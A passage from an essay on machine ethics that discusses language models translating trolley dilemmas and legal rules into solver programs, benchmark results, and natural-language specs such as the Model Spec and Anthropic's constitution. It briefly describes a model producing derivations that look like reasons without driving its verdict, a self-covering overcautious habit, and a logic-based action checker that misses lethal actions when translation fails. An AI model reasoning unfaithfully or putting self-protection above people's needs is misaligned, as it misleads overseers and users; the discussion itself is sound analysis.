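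The same method could be used to learn exceptions to the permission rule, but it would need more than the three standard trolley cases, because several different exceptions fit those three equally well. Learning therefore replaces some of the work of writing rules with the work of judging cases. This is consistent with the weaker form of the fourth premise. Dyoub and colleagues still want ethicists to approve the rules the system learns.

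### Language models that write the program

The chatbot's training had one more requirement: somebody or something had to turn each sentence into logical facts. Language models can now do this for whole stories. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, the language model Gemma-4 31B receives a passage of text, extracts its moral dilemmas and writes each one as constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. For Hank's choice, the constraints might amount to this:

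    Facts:   if divert, the man dies
             if not divert, two people die
    Duty A:  divert
    Duty B:  not divert

Z3 could show that Hank can't fulfil both duties, but not which one should take priority. Even the conflict comes partly from the prompt, which instructs the model to make the two duties mutually exclusive where possible.

Law provides a better test of translation, since the rules are written down and many questions have known answers. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, collected 6,232 tasks about American taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and the facts of the case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let a solver work out the answer. The table gives the best score that any of eight general-purpose models achieved on the hardest cases:

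| Task | Writing a program | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 90.8 | 37.8 |
| Amount of tax owed | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 46.8 | 32.1 |
| Claims about tax, yes or no | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals, accepted or dismissed | 65.9 | 71.5 |

The first two rows show percentages of correct answers. The other rows show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to both possible answers. The hard sets contain 28 to 80 cases, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Writing a program clearly helped with baggage fees, but only when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 90.8% with examples and 18.5% without.

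Dou and colleagues also examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax tasks, the models often chose the right rule but entered a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. In the baggage-fee tasks, most errors were numerical. The solver ran many of the faulty programs without reporting an error.

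All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The trolley cases are also much shorter than the tax rules, which run to about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). But the legal tasks are easier in one way, because the models receive the relevant rules. A robot with a moral problem may have to decide which rules are relevant, and there is often no agreed answer to check its answer against.

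More recent work suggests that good translation is possible. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) had language models write logical constraints for neural networks. The best models' formulas performed about as well as hand-made ones, but smaller models struggled, and the results depended on how well the constraints were described. The experiments covered only propositional logic, which has no variables for people or actions, so a rule such as "an action is abnormal if it moves someone who then dies" would need a separate copy for each action and person.

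### Can people still see the reasons?

If a neural network writes the program, part of the process that logic was meant to make readable becomes opaque again. The solver's steps remain clear, but *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, notes that a solver guarantees correctness only with respect to its inputs.

Suppose a language model reads the footbridge story and writes `direct_kill(throw)`. Nobody can see exactly why it wrote that line, and the same would be true if a human programmer had written it. In both cases, a reader can compare the line with the story and object to it. To that extent, a translated program is still much easier to check than a bare verdict.

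Omissions are harder to find because no line in the program shows that a fact is missing. A reader has to compare the program with the story, and a robot by the track doesn't have time for that. *Know Your Limits* reviews earlier work which found that programs written by language models are often incomplete or inconsistent.

The real reason for a verdict might also be missing from the program. A language model trained on many discussions of the footbridge case could already be biased toward forbidding the push and write whatever facts lead to that result. The derivation would then look like a reason without having influenced the decision. In *Know Your Limits*, the language model was most accurate when it did the formal reasoning itself, rather than answering directly or translating the problem for a solver. But the paper warns that this gain may come with less faithful reasoning, meaning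 that the stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

Having a model translate each story into a logic program several times would catch some random errors, but the model could make the same mistake every time. A better check is to change the story's surface details and keep its causal structure, for example by replacing the trolley with a runaway mine cart. If the new program differs from the original in more than its names, the translation depends on something other than the causal facts.

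It is probably safest if the language model supplies only physical facts, such as who moved and what hit whom, while people write the moral rules and review them in advance. The solver can then derive whether an action is a direct killing. This makes the fifth premise more plausible than it was in 2018, since a program could handle a new story without anyone coding it by hand. But it works only for moral rules that use physical conditions, because a rule about intentions or consent would require the language model to make harder judgments.

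### Rules in ordinary language

By contrast, the developers of the most widely used AI systems generally write long documents in ordinary English about how a model should behave, publish them and use them in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for Claude a constitution.

The Model Spec combines rules that nobody may override with defaults that a developer or user can change. These defaults resemble logical rules with an abnormality condition, but the trained model, rather than a solver, has to recognise when an exception applies. Training doesn't guarantee that it will.

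In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic explains why it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that they make violations easier to identify. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose, as when the smart home left its residents in a fire. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious cases, such as helping someone make biological weapons.

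Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule could affect its behaviour more widely. If a model learned to recommend professional help even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might also learn to prioritise covering itself over people's needs in other situations. Logic programs have an advantage, because a programmer can add a rule about lights without changing how the program treats lies. But Anthropic can ask for good judgment in a document and rely on what the model has learned about people, whereas a logic program can use only the conditions someone has defined.

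A developer could have a logic program check a language model's proposed actions against a few fixed prohibitions. The check would be only as reliable as the translation of each action into logic. A ban on killing would not block a lethal action if the translation failed to record that the action would kill someone.
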